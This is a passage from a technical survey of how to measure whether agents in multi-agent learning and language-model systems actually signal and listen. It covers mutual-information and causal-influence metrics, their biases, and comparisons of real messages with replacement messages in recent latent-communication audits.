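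The filter already depends on how the listener responds to messages. An agent that ignores all messages has zero influence at every step, so any step with positive influence already involves some listening. A high IC across the selected steps adds only that particular messages tended to go with particular actions. This is still informative, because the filter does not guarantee it. The listener with random payoffs would have high influence in half of its rounds, and IC would be zero in those rounds too.

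The size of the score is harder to interpret. Some steps are always at or above the mean, however small it is. A listener that acts almost entirely on the shared coin and responds only slightly to the message could therefore pass the filter and score nearly 1 bit, almost all of it due to the coin. Applying the same filter to the ordinary agents would help show how much the selection contributes to the score.

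### Estimating IC from a limited sample

Researchers usually estimate IC by putting observed frequencies into the formula. The result is never below zero, so when the true value is zero, chance can only push the estimate up. A standard approximation for the average excess is

(M − 1)(A − 1) / 2N nats,

where M is the number of messages, A is the number of actions and N is the number of observations.

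The matrix games with random messages provide a check on the formula, because SC has the same bias and its true value there was zero. With 1,000 test games per run, the formula gives 0.0015 nats for the 2x2 games, 0.0075 for the 4x4 games and 0.0315 for the 8x8 games. Lowe and colleagues reported 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016. The 8x8 figure is about half the predicted value, perhaps because the agents rarely used some of their eight actions.

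These amounts are small, but the bias grows as the sample shrinks. The influence filter keeps only about a tenth of the steps, which makes the bias about ten times as large. Choosing the highest score among the 20 ordered pairs of five agents raises the result further.

A permutation test accounts for the bias. The researcher shuffles the messages so that each is paired with an action from another occasion, recomputes the mutual information, and repeats this a few hundred times. The shuffled data have the same numbers of messages and actions, so their scores have the same bias. If the real score is higher than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the researcher concludes that messages and actions are related. But the test doesn't show why they are related, and the listener that watches the coin would pass it easily.

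### When the agents are still learning

The ordinary permutation test also assumes that observations from different times are interchangeable. Agents in training violate this assumption because their policies change.

Suppose the speaker sends A 90 percent of the time and the listener goes left 90 percent of the time in the first half of training, and both figures drop to 10 percent in the second half. Within each half, the message and the action are independent. Over the whole run, A coincides with left in 41 percent of rounds and B with right in another 41 percent, so IC is 0.32 bits. Training time plays the same role as the coin. Shuffling across the whole run destroys the correlation, so the real score looks highly significant.

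Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on pairs of agents taken from separate runs, so neither agent could have affected the other. The agents learned to play a public goods game, in which each player decides whether to cooperate. They began by acting at random and explored less and less until about round 7,800 of 12,000. The permutation test found significant mutual information between the two agents' actions in all 400 pairs when it used the whole run, but in only 2.2 percent of pairs when it used just the last 4,000 rounds.

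Most of their experiments used transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's action helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own last action predicts. This failed in the same way, with false positives in all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 of 2,000 in a congestion game. Having each agent reduce its exploration at its own rate did not help. The test also failed on random sequences of zeros and ones, generated without agents, when the frequency of ones drifted. With the same overall frequency but no drift, the false positive rate was 5.8 percent, close to the intended 5.

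Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend dividing the run into blocks and shuffling only within each block, so that the shuffled data drift in the same way as the real data. With 32 blocks, the false positive rate for transfer entropy was 5.25 percent in the public goods game and 5.50 percent in the congestion game. The rate was still 9.80 percent when each public goods game had four learners instead of one, and it reached 31.75 percent for artificial sequences that drifted quickly within a block.

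A simpler way to measure IC is to stop training and collect messages and actions from fixed policies, as Lowe and colleagues did for their test games. This removes drift due to learning, but agents that behave differently early and late in an episode could still cause a similar problem.

### Numbers exchanged by language models

*When Numbers Start Talking* uses a permutation test on the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's choice, a quantity very close to IC. Four language models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) each played against a copy of themselves in four two-player games. Each player was instructed to be cooperative or selfish, and the players saw each other's ten-number messages before choosing an action.

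The numbers came from three sources. Some players were told to send a message, others were told only to output random numbers, and in a control condition a random number generator supplied the numbers. The table shows in how many combinations of model, game, personalities and number format the relation was significant at the 5 percent level:

| Source of the numbers | One-round games | Ten-round games |
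|---|---|---|
| Model told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Model told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty, so the generator's numbers had no detectable effect. Because these messages rarely repeat a number, the most frequent number may be a poor summary of them. The paper therefore repeats the one-round test with the average of each message's ten numbers, sorting the averages into four equal groups. The relation was significant in 28 of 117 combinations for numbers from the models and in 3 of 53 for numbers from the generator.

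The noise control makes it unlikely that estimation bias explains the result, but it does not rule out a common cause. The paper acknowledges this problem for the ten-round games, where the shared history could affect both the messages and the choices. It argues that the one-round games avoid the problem because they have no history, the personalities are fixed, and only the received message varies from run to run.

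But the receiver's own message also varies, and the receiver can see it when choosing. The second player writes after reading the first player's message. In one run, the first player sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and the second replied with the same sequence shifted forward two terms. The first player's message could therefore affect both the reply and the first player's own choice, even if that player ignores the reply.

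Pairs with one cooperative and one selfish player raise a further difficulty, because the test as described pools both players' choices. In the most common exchange between two such GPT-4o players in the game Snowdrift, the cooperative player sent only 3s and cooperated, while the selfish player sent only 5s and defected. If every run went like this, players who received 5s would always cooperate and players who received 3s would always defect, so the mutual information would be 1 bit even if neither player read anything. If the shuffling mixes the two players' messages, the test would count this as significant. The problem could not show up with the generator's numbers, because they do not depend on which player appears to send them. Testing each player's choices separately would remove this difficulty. The paper gives its counts by source and number format, not by pairing, so it is unclear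 how many of the significant results come from mixed pairs.

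## Causal influence: what happens to the listener when the message is changed

To tell apart the two listeners that see the coin, a researcher can send both of them message B when the coin shows heads. The listener that acts on the coin would go left as usual, and the listener that acts on the message would go right. Setting the message by hand like this is called an intervention.

### The definition of positive listening

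Lowe and colleagues define positive listening by such a change. An agent with policy π exhibits it if another agent has some message m for which

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0.

Here o is the listener's observation, **0** is a vector of zeros in place of the message, and ‖·‖_τ is a distance between the agent's expected trajectories. The agent listens if at least one message would make it behave differently than the zeros would.

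This definition is as loose as the one for positive signaling. A single message that changes the listener's behavior is enough, even if the speaker rarely sends it or the change is harmful. The definition also compares the message with a blank, which is a row of zeros. In the matrix games, every message is a row of zeros with a single 1 in it, so a network never receives the blank in training. A listener that goes left after message A, left after message B and right after the blank meets the definition, even though which message arrives makes no difference to what it does.

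Lowe and colleagues' informal description of positive listening includes agents that update their beliefs, but their formula covers only behavior. A listener that learns something from a message but has no opportunity to act on it therefore does not meet the formal definition.

If all the weights that connect the message to the first layer of the agent's network are zero, the agent cannot be listening, but nonzero weights are weak evidence that it is. In the matrix games, these weights were about as large as the weights on the payoff tables, although the messages had almost no effect.

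### One-step CIC, line by line

The causal influence of communication (CIC) turns the yes-or-no definition into a quantity. The one-step version considers only the listener's next action. For each test game, the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues works as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation.
2. For every possible message m, read from the speaker's network the probability p(m) that it would send m here. Then feed m to the listener's network and read off p(a|m), the probability of each action a.
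3. Multiply the two to get the joint probability p(a, m) = p(a|m) · p(m).
4. Add up the joint probabilities over all messages to get p(a).
5. Add up p(a, m) · log( p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ) over all messages and actions.

CIC is the average of the last result over all test games. The printed loop handles one message at a time, but p(a) depends on all of them, so a program has to finish step 3 for every message before it starts step 4. The intervention happens in step 2, where the listener's network receives messages that the speaker may not have sent, while the listener's observation stays the same.

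Take the listener that sees random payoffs and responds to the speaker's announcement, but let it make a mistake one time in ten. In one game its best response is to match the announcement, and the speaker is equally likely to announce either action. The joint probabilities are:

| | "I will play 1" | "I will play 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Listener plays 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Listener plays 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

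Each action has probability 0.5. The common cells each contribute 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.382, and the rare cells each contribute 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.116. The total is 0.53 bits.

In a game where the best response is to do the opposite, the two columns swap and the total is again 0.53 bits. In the other half of the games, the same action is best whatever the speaker announces, and the total is zero. CIC is therefore about 0.27 bits, although IC for the same listener is zero. CIC detects the listening because it calculates the mutual information within each game before averaging.

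### The influence of a single message

Jaques and colleagues start from one message and ask how the listener would have acted if the speaker had sent something else. Their measure of influence is

c = D_KL[ p(a|m, s) ‖ p(a|s) ], where p(a|s) = Σ p(a|m̃, s) · p(m̃|s).

Here s is the listener's situation, m is the message it received, and the sum runs over every message m̃ that the speaker might have sent. The first distribution is the listener's policy given the actual message. The second is its policy averaged over the possible messages. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

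D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If several agents receive the message, their scores are added together.

Suppose a listener goes left 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent of the time after B, and the speaker sends A nine times in ten. On average the listener goes left 82 percent of the time. The influence of A is only 0.04 bits, because that average already consists mostly of responses to A. The influence of the rare message B is 1.79 bits.

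Weighting each score by how often the speaker sends the message gives 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786, or about 0.21 bits. This is exactly the mutual information between message and action in that situation, as a short derivation shows:

Σ_m p(m|s) · D_KL[ p(a|m, s) ‖ p(a|s) ]

= Σ_m Σ_a p(m|s) · p(a|m, s) · log( p(a|m, s) / p(a|s) )

= Σ_m Σ_a p(a, m|s) · log( p(a, m|s) / (p(a|s) · p(m|s)) ).

The first step writes out the divergence. The second replaces p(m|s) · p(a|m, s) with the joint probability and multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by p(m|s). The last line is the mutual information in situation s, and its average over situations is the conditional mutual information I(a; m|s). Jaques and colleagues give this proof for influence through actions, and the same steps work for messages. Step 5 of the CIC algorithm computes the same sum, so CIC is the average influence of the speaker's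 messages, as long as both calculations use the same message probabilities.

### Speakers that never vary their message

Because of those probabilities, CIC can fail to distinguish a listener that follows every message from one that ignores them. In the coin example, the speaker always sends A when the coin shows heads, so p(A) is 1 and p(B) is 0. The algorithm tests how the listener would respond to B, but gives the result a weight of zero. Only A is left, and p(a) is the same as p(a|A), so the logarithm is zero and CIC is zero for both listeners.

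CIC can be zero even when the two agents observe different things. In the two-state game, the listener sees only the message, but the algorithm takes p(m) from the speaker's network, given what the speaker observes. A perfect speaker always sends A in state 0, so p(m) puts all its weight on one message. A pair that communicates perfectly and earns the full reward in every round therefore has a CIC of zero.

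The next table shows what happens as the speaker gets worse. The listener always answers A with act 0 and B with act 1, and all values are in bits:

| Speaker | Information about the state | CIC as printed | CIC with equal message weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slips | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slips one time in 100 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Slips one time in five | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Sends A or B at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

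The printed CIC rises as the messages become less informative. For this listener, it equals H(m|state), the variation in messages that the state does not explain, which here comes from the speaker's mistakes. For any listener, it cannot exceed H(m|state).

Jaques and colleagues instead weight each message by its probability given what the listener observes. A listener that cannot see the state has no way to predict the message, so in the two-state game both messages have weight 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. The coin example still scores zero, because the listener's observation determines the message.

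Drawing the messages from a fixed distribution solves both cases. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) proposed this in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* after considering a milder form of the problem, in which a speaker almost always sends u, very rarely sends v, and the listener replies with whatever it received. A sample of their exchanges would contain almost nothing but u followed by u, so the estimated mutual information would be close to zero. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm tests v even when the speaker doesn't send it, but still gives v hardly any weight. Feeding the listener u and v equally often makes the message's effect on the reply obvious. With equal weights in the coin example, the listener that follows the message scores 1 bit and the one that watches the coin scores zero.

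Equal weights also make the score count responses to messages the speaker never sends. In four of the sixteen pairings in the two-state game, the speaker always sends the same message, but the listener would act differently if it received a different one. This listener scores 1 bit, although the messages make no difference in actual play. That score is right for positive listening, which concerns what the listener would do, but it would be wrong as a measure of how much the agents communicate.

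### The CIC values in the matrix games

Lowe and colleagues computed CIC over 1,000 test games, using agents from five training runs with random payoffs. The table adds the natural logarithm of the number of messages, with all values after the second column in nats:

| Game | Messages | Lowest CIC | Log of number of messages | Average CIC | Average minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
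| 4x4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| 8x8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

The average of 1.408 nats for two actions cannot be mutual information, because mutual information never exceeds the uncertainty about the action, which is at most 0.693 nats for two actions. The averages for four and eight actions also exceed their limits (1.386 and 2.079 nats). Lowe and colleagues say the lowest value occurs when changing the message has no effect, and mutual information would then be zero. The reported figures therefore seem to be mutual information plus a constant, so the last column is the one to read.

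A small error would produce exactly this constant. If the calculation gave each of the M messages a weight of 1/M but used p(a|m) in place of p(a, m) inside the logarithm, every fraction would be M times too large and the score would rise by ln M. This explanation is inferred from the numbers. If it is right, the calculation used equal weights rather than the speaker's own probabilities. With the speaker's probabilities, the constant would have been smaller in any game where the speaker preferred some messages, and the lowest values would have been below those in the table. The low scores are therefore probably not a result of speakers that never vary their message.

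An excess of 0.022 nats is a weak effect. A listener would score about that much if it chose a given action 60 percent of the time after one message and 40 percent after another, with both messages equally likely. The effect was uneven across games. In 89.3 percent of the 2x2 games, CIC was within 2 percent of its lowest value, an excess of less than 0.028 nats. In the remaining tenth or so, the excess could have averaged as much as 0.2 nats. Messages may therefore have had a real influence on some of the 2x2 agents in a minority of games. In the 8x8 games, 99.9 percent of the scores were within 2 percent of the lowest value.

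### What has to stay the same

A change in the listener's behavior shows the effect of the message only if nothing else that affects the action has changed. This was fairly easy to ensure in the matrix games, where agents had no memory of earlier rounds. But each listener also sent a message, which its network took as input when choosing an action. If the listener sent its message second, that message may have been a reply to the first. Keeping the reply fixed isolates the direct effect of the first message, while letting it change also includes the effect that passes through the reply. The printed algorithm leaves the reply out, so it is unclear which effect it measures.

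Most agents in larger worlds do have a memory. Those of Jaques and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The full formula therefore includes this state, u, alongside the observation:

c = D_KL[ p(a|m, s, u) ‖ p(a|s, u) ].

Suppose a speaker sends a robot the message A at each of ten steps. The robot heads east because of the first message and keeps going. An observer would see A and east together ten times. If a researcher restores the robot's memory as it was at step 10 and changes only the tenth message, the robot still heads east, so the tenth message had no effect.

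This test is simple in a simulation because the researcher can save the listener's observation and memory and run its network again with another message. Jaques and colleagues call the result a counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened in one situation, whereas an intervention in the usual sense gives the average effect over many situations.

The other agents' messages must also stay fixed, and this can hide listening. Suppose a robot returns to base if either of two scouts sends A, and both do. Changing one scout's message makes no difference because the other still sends A, so each message has zero influence, even though the robot would have stayed out if neither scout had sent A.

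### Messages that work over several steps

In the example of the robot heading east, the first message did all the work, but a measurement at step 10 treats it as part of the robot's memory and gives it no credit. Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover all the messages that a listener has received so far. They write xₜ for the listener's history of observations, actions and messages up to step t, and x′ₜ for the same history with the messages removed. Multi-step CIC is

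CIC(xₜ) = H(aₜ|x′ₜ) − H(aₜ|xₜ),

the drop in uncertainty about the listener's action once the messages are known.

They set this drop in entropy equal to D_KL[ p(aₜ|xₜ) ‖ p(aₜ|x′ₜ) ], but the two are equal only when averaged over messages. With the speaker that sends A nine times in ten, the entropy of the listener's action falls from 0.68 to 0.47 bits after either message, a drop of 0.21. The divergence is 0.04 bits for A and 1.79 bits for B. Weighted by how often each message is sent, it also averages 0.21 bits, but unlike the drop in entropy, it shows that B had the larger effect.

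Calculating the score requires knowing how the listener would act if it knew nothing about the messages. Eccles and colleagues ran the listener's network on the same observations and actions with zeros in place of the messages, and trained its output to match the listener's actual policy. Many different message sequences can accompany the same observations and actions, so the closest match is the average policy over those sequences. Because of this training, the zeros are an input the network has been trained on, unlike the blank in the definition of positive listening.

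Multi-step CIC can still be low when an early message has a lasting effect, because x′ₜ includes the listener's past actions. A robot that has gone east for nine steps will probably go east again, so the messages add little to a prediction of its next action. The score would be high when the robot first turns east and low from then on.

Eccles and colleagues used this idea to train listeners. They added a training term that encouraged the listener's policy with messages to differ from its policy without them. They measured the difference as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which made training more stable than the divergence did. The term was meant to get the listener to respond at all, so that the speaker would have something to learn from. They warned that most ways of responding to messages are unhelpful, especially before the speaker has a good code.

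In their first test, each agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener had to name the sum. They counted a run as good if the final reward averaged more than 0.2, where agents can earn 0.1 without communicating. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had trouble finding it. A good run there was one that beat every run without communication. Each figure comes from 50 runs:

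| Added to training | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Encouragement to listen | 88% | 64% |
| Encouragement to signal | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

When Eccles and colleagues used one-step CIC instead, they found no improvement over their baseline. They do not explain why, but repetition may be part of the reason. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and kept signaling whether the treasure was there. Once the listener has received the same symbol twenty times, another repetition adds very little.

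They also changed the trained agents' messages over a longer period. After the first 100 steps of an episode, they replaced every message the finder sent with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. In the typical run, the other agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged. In the run with the highest reward, the figures were 41 and 85. Because this test measures the agent's behavior over many steps, it is closer to the definition of positive listening than any measure of the next action.

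### Message effect

Bouchacourt and Baroni applied their fixed distribution of messages in a game with two-way conversation. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until either of them picks a tool, and both earn 1 if it is the better tool for the fruit. The message effect (ME) of a symbol m is

ME = D_KL[ p(z|m) ‖ p̃(z) ],

where z is the receiver's next choice together with its next message, and p̃(z) is the average of the receiver's responses when all ten symbols are equally likely. The receiver's input and memory stay fixed, as does the sender's decision to continue the game. Bouchacourt and Baroni call the communication in a game bilateral if at least one message in each direction has an effect above 0.1.

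These are the results for fruits that the agents knew from training:

| | No channel, no memory | Channel, no memory | No channel, memory | Channel, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool chosen | 84.8% | 96.9% | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| ME of the fruit player's messages | 0.13 | 5.0 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| ME of the tool player's messages | 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Games with bilateral communication | 1.4% | 88% | 3.8% | 78% |

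With a communication channel, the agents chose better tools and usually affected each other. The fruit player's messages had the larger effect, probably because the tool player makes the final choice in most games and needs to know about the fruit.

Memory improved performance but lowered message effect. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that agents with memory also conveyed information by when they chose to stop or continue. For example, a tool player without a message channel learned to continue if its first tool had a round end. Message effect cannot detect this signal because it holds the decision to continue fixed.

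The outcome z also includes the receiver's next message, so an agent that repeated each symbol it received would have a high message effect even if its choice of tool never changed. The gain in performance makes it unlikely that the agents were only repeating symbols, but the message effect scores alone cannot rule it out.

An exact calculation could not produce the largest scores. The average response p̃(z) includes the response to the actual message with a weight of one tenth, so the fraction inside the logarithm cannot exceed 10, and ME cannot exceed 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. Bouchacourt and Baroni probably got an average of 5.0 because they drew ten replacement symbols at random instead of using each symbol once. Ten random draws leave out any given symbol about 35 percent of the time, and when the actual message is left out of the average, ME has no upper limit. The contrast between agents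 with and without a channel is far too large to come from this alone, but the sizes of the high scores mean little.

The agents without a channel had only ever received one fixed dummy symbol, so they could not have learned to interpret any others. Replacing that symbol still produced average effects of 0.05 to 0.13, around the bilateral measure's 0.1 threshold for counting an effect. A network can respond to an unfamiliar symbol simply because it was never trained to ignore it, and the 2019 definition counts that response as positive listening.

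## What the real message is compared with

Every test for listening compares an agent's behavior when it receives the real message with its behavior when something else replaces the message. The choice of replacement can completely change the result.

Suppose the listener in the two-state game also has a blurred view of the state, which is right 80 percent of the time. The speaker is always right, so the listener has learned to follow the message. If no message arrives, it falls back on its own view. With the real message it succeeds every time. A short calculation gives its success rate with other inputs:

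| In place of the real message | Success | Apparent value of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the listener uses its own view | 80% | 20 points |
| A blank that confuses the listener, so that it always performs act 0 | 50% | 50 points |
| A random symbol | 50% | 50 points |
| The message from another round, picked at random | 50% | 50 points |
| The message from a round with the other state | 0% | 100 points |
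| A message that the listener writes from its own view | 80% | 20 points |

The listener is the same in every row. The real message prevents 20 errors in 100 rounds, so if a row's difference is more than 20 points, the replacement caused the extra errors.

### No channel during training

Training separate agents without a channel avoids unfamiliar input. Lowe and colleagues recommend always measuring how much a channel increases reward. They list an increase as sufficient evidence of both signaling and listening, but either can occur without it.

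Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, used the gain as their measure of listening. Their speakers did not learn from reward what to send. Each one compressed its view into a short message, and training pushed it toward messages from which a second network could rebuild the view. In one game, each of two agents saw a photograph and had to name what the other's photograph showed, with ten possible answers. In another, two agents on a grid had to open a red door before a blue one. These are the gains in average reward over agents without a channel, with 95 percent intervals:

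| How speakers learned | Photographs | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| From reward | 0.017 ± 0.022 | −0.030 ± 0.155 |
| From reward, with the added training terms of Eccles and colleagues | 0.060 ± 0.029 | 0.552 ± 0.155 |
| By compressing their view | 0.266 ± 0.058 | 0.807 ± 0.185 |

In the photograph game, only a message can tell an agent what the other one sees, so a gain there requires listening. The door game is less clear, since one agent can open both doors by itself. The agents also computed their messages from the same image features that they used to choose actions, so learning to compress may have improved their vision. Training agents to compress their view but scrambling their messages would show how much of the 0.807 came from communication. Most of it probably did, because the doors were on opposite sides of a ten-by-ten grid and each agent saw only a three-by-three area, yet the agent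 that opened the blue door became much more decisive as soon as the red one was open.

A gain in reward does not prove signaling, contrary to the summary by Lowe and colleagues. Suppose two guards must stand at the same one of two gates to stop a thief who has studied their habits. Without a channel, they can do no better than pick gates independently at random, which stops the thief one time in four. Suppose a third agent, which observes nothing and takes no other action, then sends both guards the same random symbol each time. The guards can use the symbol to choose the same gate as each other and stop the thief half the time. The channel doubles their reward and both guards listen, but the messages don't depend on anything the speaker observes or does.

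### Silence and zeros

Training a second set of agents takes a lot of compute, so researchers often silence the channel of trained agents instead. The blank message may be unfamiliar to the agents, but this is less of a problem if silence was part of their training. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, agents could choose a silence symbol and were penalized slightly for speaking. Silencing the channel lowered their accuracy on the action that depends on the partner's state from 0.911 to 0.333, which is chance for three states. Accuracy on the action that depends on their own state was 0.975 with or without messages. It would have fallen too if silence had disrupted the whole network, so a task that doesn't need the message is a useful check for such disruption.

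Zeros can do far more damage in language models. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) studied systems in which one model sends another its key-value cache, the internal numbers it stores for text it has already processed. In one test, the sender read four pairings of made-up names and code words, and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given code word. When the cache contained zeros, a receiver built on Qwen3-8B was right only 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the zeros must have disrupted the receiver as well as depriving it of information.

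The same model can answer many medical exam questions without help. On these, zeroing the cache lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while substituting a cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.3 to 2.1. The drop from zeroing is therefore weak evidence that the message was valuable.

### Random symbols and noise

When agents have a small vocabulary, a random symbol is at least familiar to the listener. But a listener that acts on it will often do the wrong thing, as in the calculation above, so comparing the real message with a random one combines the benefit of good information with the harm of bad information.

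When messages are made of continuous numbers, a random replacement isn't even familiar to the receiver. Cheng and colleagues filled caches with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real ones, and none of the 2,500 answers to the medical questions was right. This shows that the cache affects the receiver's computation, but not whether the receiver uses its content.

The real message can also be compared with symbols from an unfamiliar speaker. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, the first symbol from a trained partner raised the probability that the receiver assigned to the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. Symbols from agents trained in other runs raised it by 0.001 on average, and in 51 of 90 pairings communication made performance worse than silence. Some codes happened to match and others clashed, so the near-zero average did not mean that the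 receivers ignored the symbols.

### Messages from another episode

A message that the same speaker sent on another occasion is in the speaker's usual form and code, so if the listener does better with the real message, the reason must be something specific to the occasion.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* compared the real message with both silence and the same sender's symbol from another episode. The researchers forced an error in a sender's symbol and measured how much more than usual the sender's next symbol helped its partner. The extra benefit was 0.075 in accuracy compared with silence and 0.079 compared with the symbol from another episode. The similar results are further evidence that silence did not disrupt these agents.

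The two comparisons can also give very different results. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) studied models that write by repeatedly revising a whole text. Two agents each received one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and they exchanged four-vector messages through a channel trained for the task. The receiver was right 72.6 percent of the time with no message, 80.8 percent with the real one and 46.8 percent with a message about a different question. Accuracy with the real message was therefore 8.2 points higher than with no message and 34.0 points higher than with the wrong one. The harm done by the wrong message accounts for 25.8 of those 34.0 points.

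Gazzaev and colleagues chose replacement messages with a different correct answer wherever possible. In a second task, where one agent had to look up a code for the other, the receiver answered correctly 9.8 percent of the time without a message and never with a replacement. It was consistently following the message it received, as in the 0 percent row of the first table.

*LatBridge* (2026) replaces the real message with one of similar length from another problem in the same branch of mathematics or the same type of household task. Comparing the two therefore leaves out the effect of any content that such problems share, such as a generally useful method. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses both an unrelated message and one with the opposite answer to distinguish the effect of missing information from that of misleading information.

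### The July 2026 audit of internal messages

Even a message with the right content may be unnecessary if the listener could have produced it alone. Zhang and Emu therefore had the receiver generate its own message for the same problem, through the same channel and with the same amount of computation. Their other three settings were no message, the real message, and messages of similar length that the sender had produced for other problems in the same test set. They defined five measures:

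| Measure | What it relates or compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The real message and whether the sender's own answer is correct | Mutual information |
| Positive listening | The real message and no message | Receiver's predictions |
| CIC | The real message and another problem's message | Receiver's predictions |
| Content-attributable gain | The real message and another problem's message | Accuracy |
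| Self-substitution gap | The real message and the receiver's own message | Accuracy |

Lowe and colleagues' CIC averages over every message the speaker might send, but the version here compares particular messages.

Zhang and Emu applied the audit to LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model work in sequence and pass on their caches. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives differences in accuracy in percentage points. The first difference is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding:

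| Task and model | Problems | Real minus none | Other problem's minus none | Real minus other problem's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

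On MATH-500, the larger model gained 10 points from the channel, but it still gained 8.13 points when the messages were about the wrong problems. The content of the messages accounted for only 1.88 points, with an interval that included zero. The smaller model's gain from content was clearer, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

The receiver's own messages helped in some cases but not others. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval for this difference also included zero. On MATH-500, the sender's message beat the larger model's own by 10.00 points. It also beat no message by 10.00 points, so the larger model scored the same with its own message as with none. Extra computation by the receiver therefore does not explain why messages about the wrong problems helped. However, with 40 problems and one run, a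 10-point difference is four answers.

Zhang and Emu measured listening and CIC partly by the change in the receiver's probabilities for its first word. These changes did not predict usefulness. Some runs with large changes showed no benefit, and runs on MATH-500 showed gains even when the changes were small. The results include no figures for positive signaling.

### Which channels carried content

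Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison between real and mismatched messages in LatentMAS with 2,500 answers per condition. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 1.52 points higher with the real cache than with a mismatched one, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with both. On ARC-Challenge, the differences were 0.20 and −0.36 points. The July audit had found differences of 5.17 and −2.29 points on GSM8K. The audits did not use identical settings, but the smaller effects in the larger sample suggest that chance accounted for much of the July differences. Cheng and colleagues could also conclude that any effect of the message's content for these models was below 2.8 points, the average gain that the developers of LatentMAS report over a version that communicates in text.

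LatentMAS can still carry content when the receiver needs it. The test with made-up names shows this, because the receiver has no other way to learn the pairings. Cheng and colleagues ran it on two more systems. KVComm passes on the cache from only some of a model's layers, 11 of 36 in this test. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. These are the percentages of correct answers, calculated from three runs of 500 questions with Qwen3-8B as the receiver:

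| System | Real cache | Cache from another question | Cache with irrelevant pairings | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

Irrelevant pairings are the best comparison here because they keep the format of the message without pointing to a wrong answer. Compared with them, the real message's content raised scores by about 76 points in LatentMAS and 8 in KVComm, and had no clear effect in C2C. Comparing the real message with zeros in C2C would have suggested a 17-point effect. The mismatched cache in LatentMAS scored below chance because the receiver used it. About 64 percent of the receiver's answers would have been right for the other question.

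C2C also did poorly in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with ordinary text messages in seven combinations of models and question sets. Text raised the number of correct answers in all seven. C2C raised it in the two with the smallest models and lowered it in the other five.

Li and colleagues also examined a more generous measure of what messages contribute. It uses an oracle, which uses the right answers to pick, for each question, the best of the answers the receiver gives alone, with a text message or with C2C. The oracle can gain even if the messages are meaningless. If a meaningless change turns five wrong answers in a hundred right and five right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the oracle takes the five corrected answers and keeps the receiver's original answers to the other five questions. Li and colleagues tested meaningless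 changes by reordering the answer options and by inserting messages written for other questions. When these changes altered as many answers as the real messages did, the changes reproduced a median of 76 percent of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone.

### Standardized messages in repeated games

When messages are text, researchers can write the replacement themselves. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari did this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026). Four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, played four two-player games for ten rounds, with six cover stories for each game. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round.

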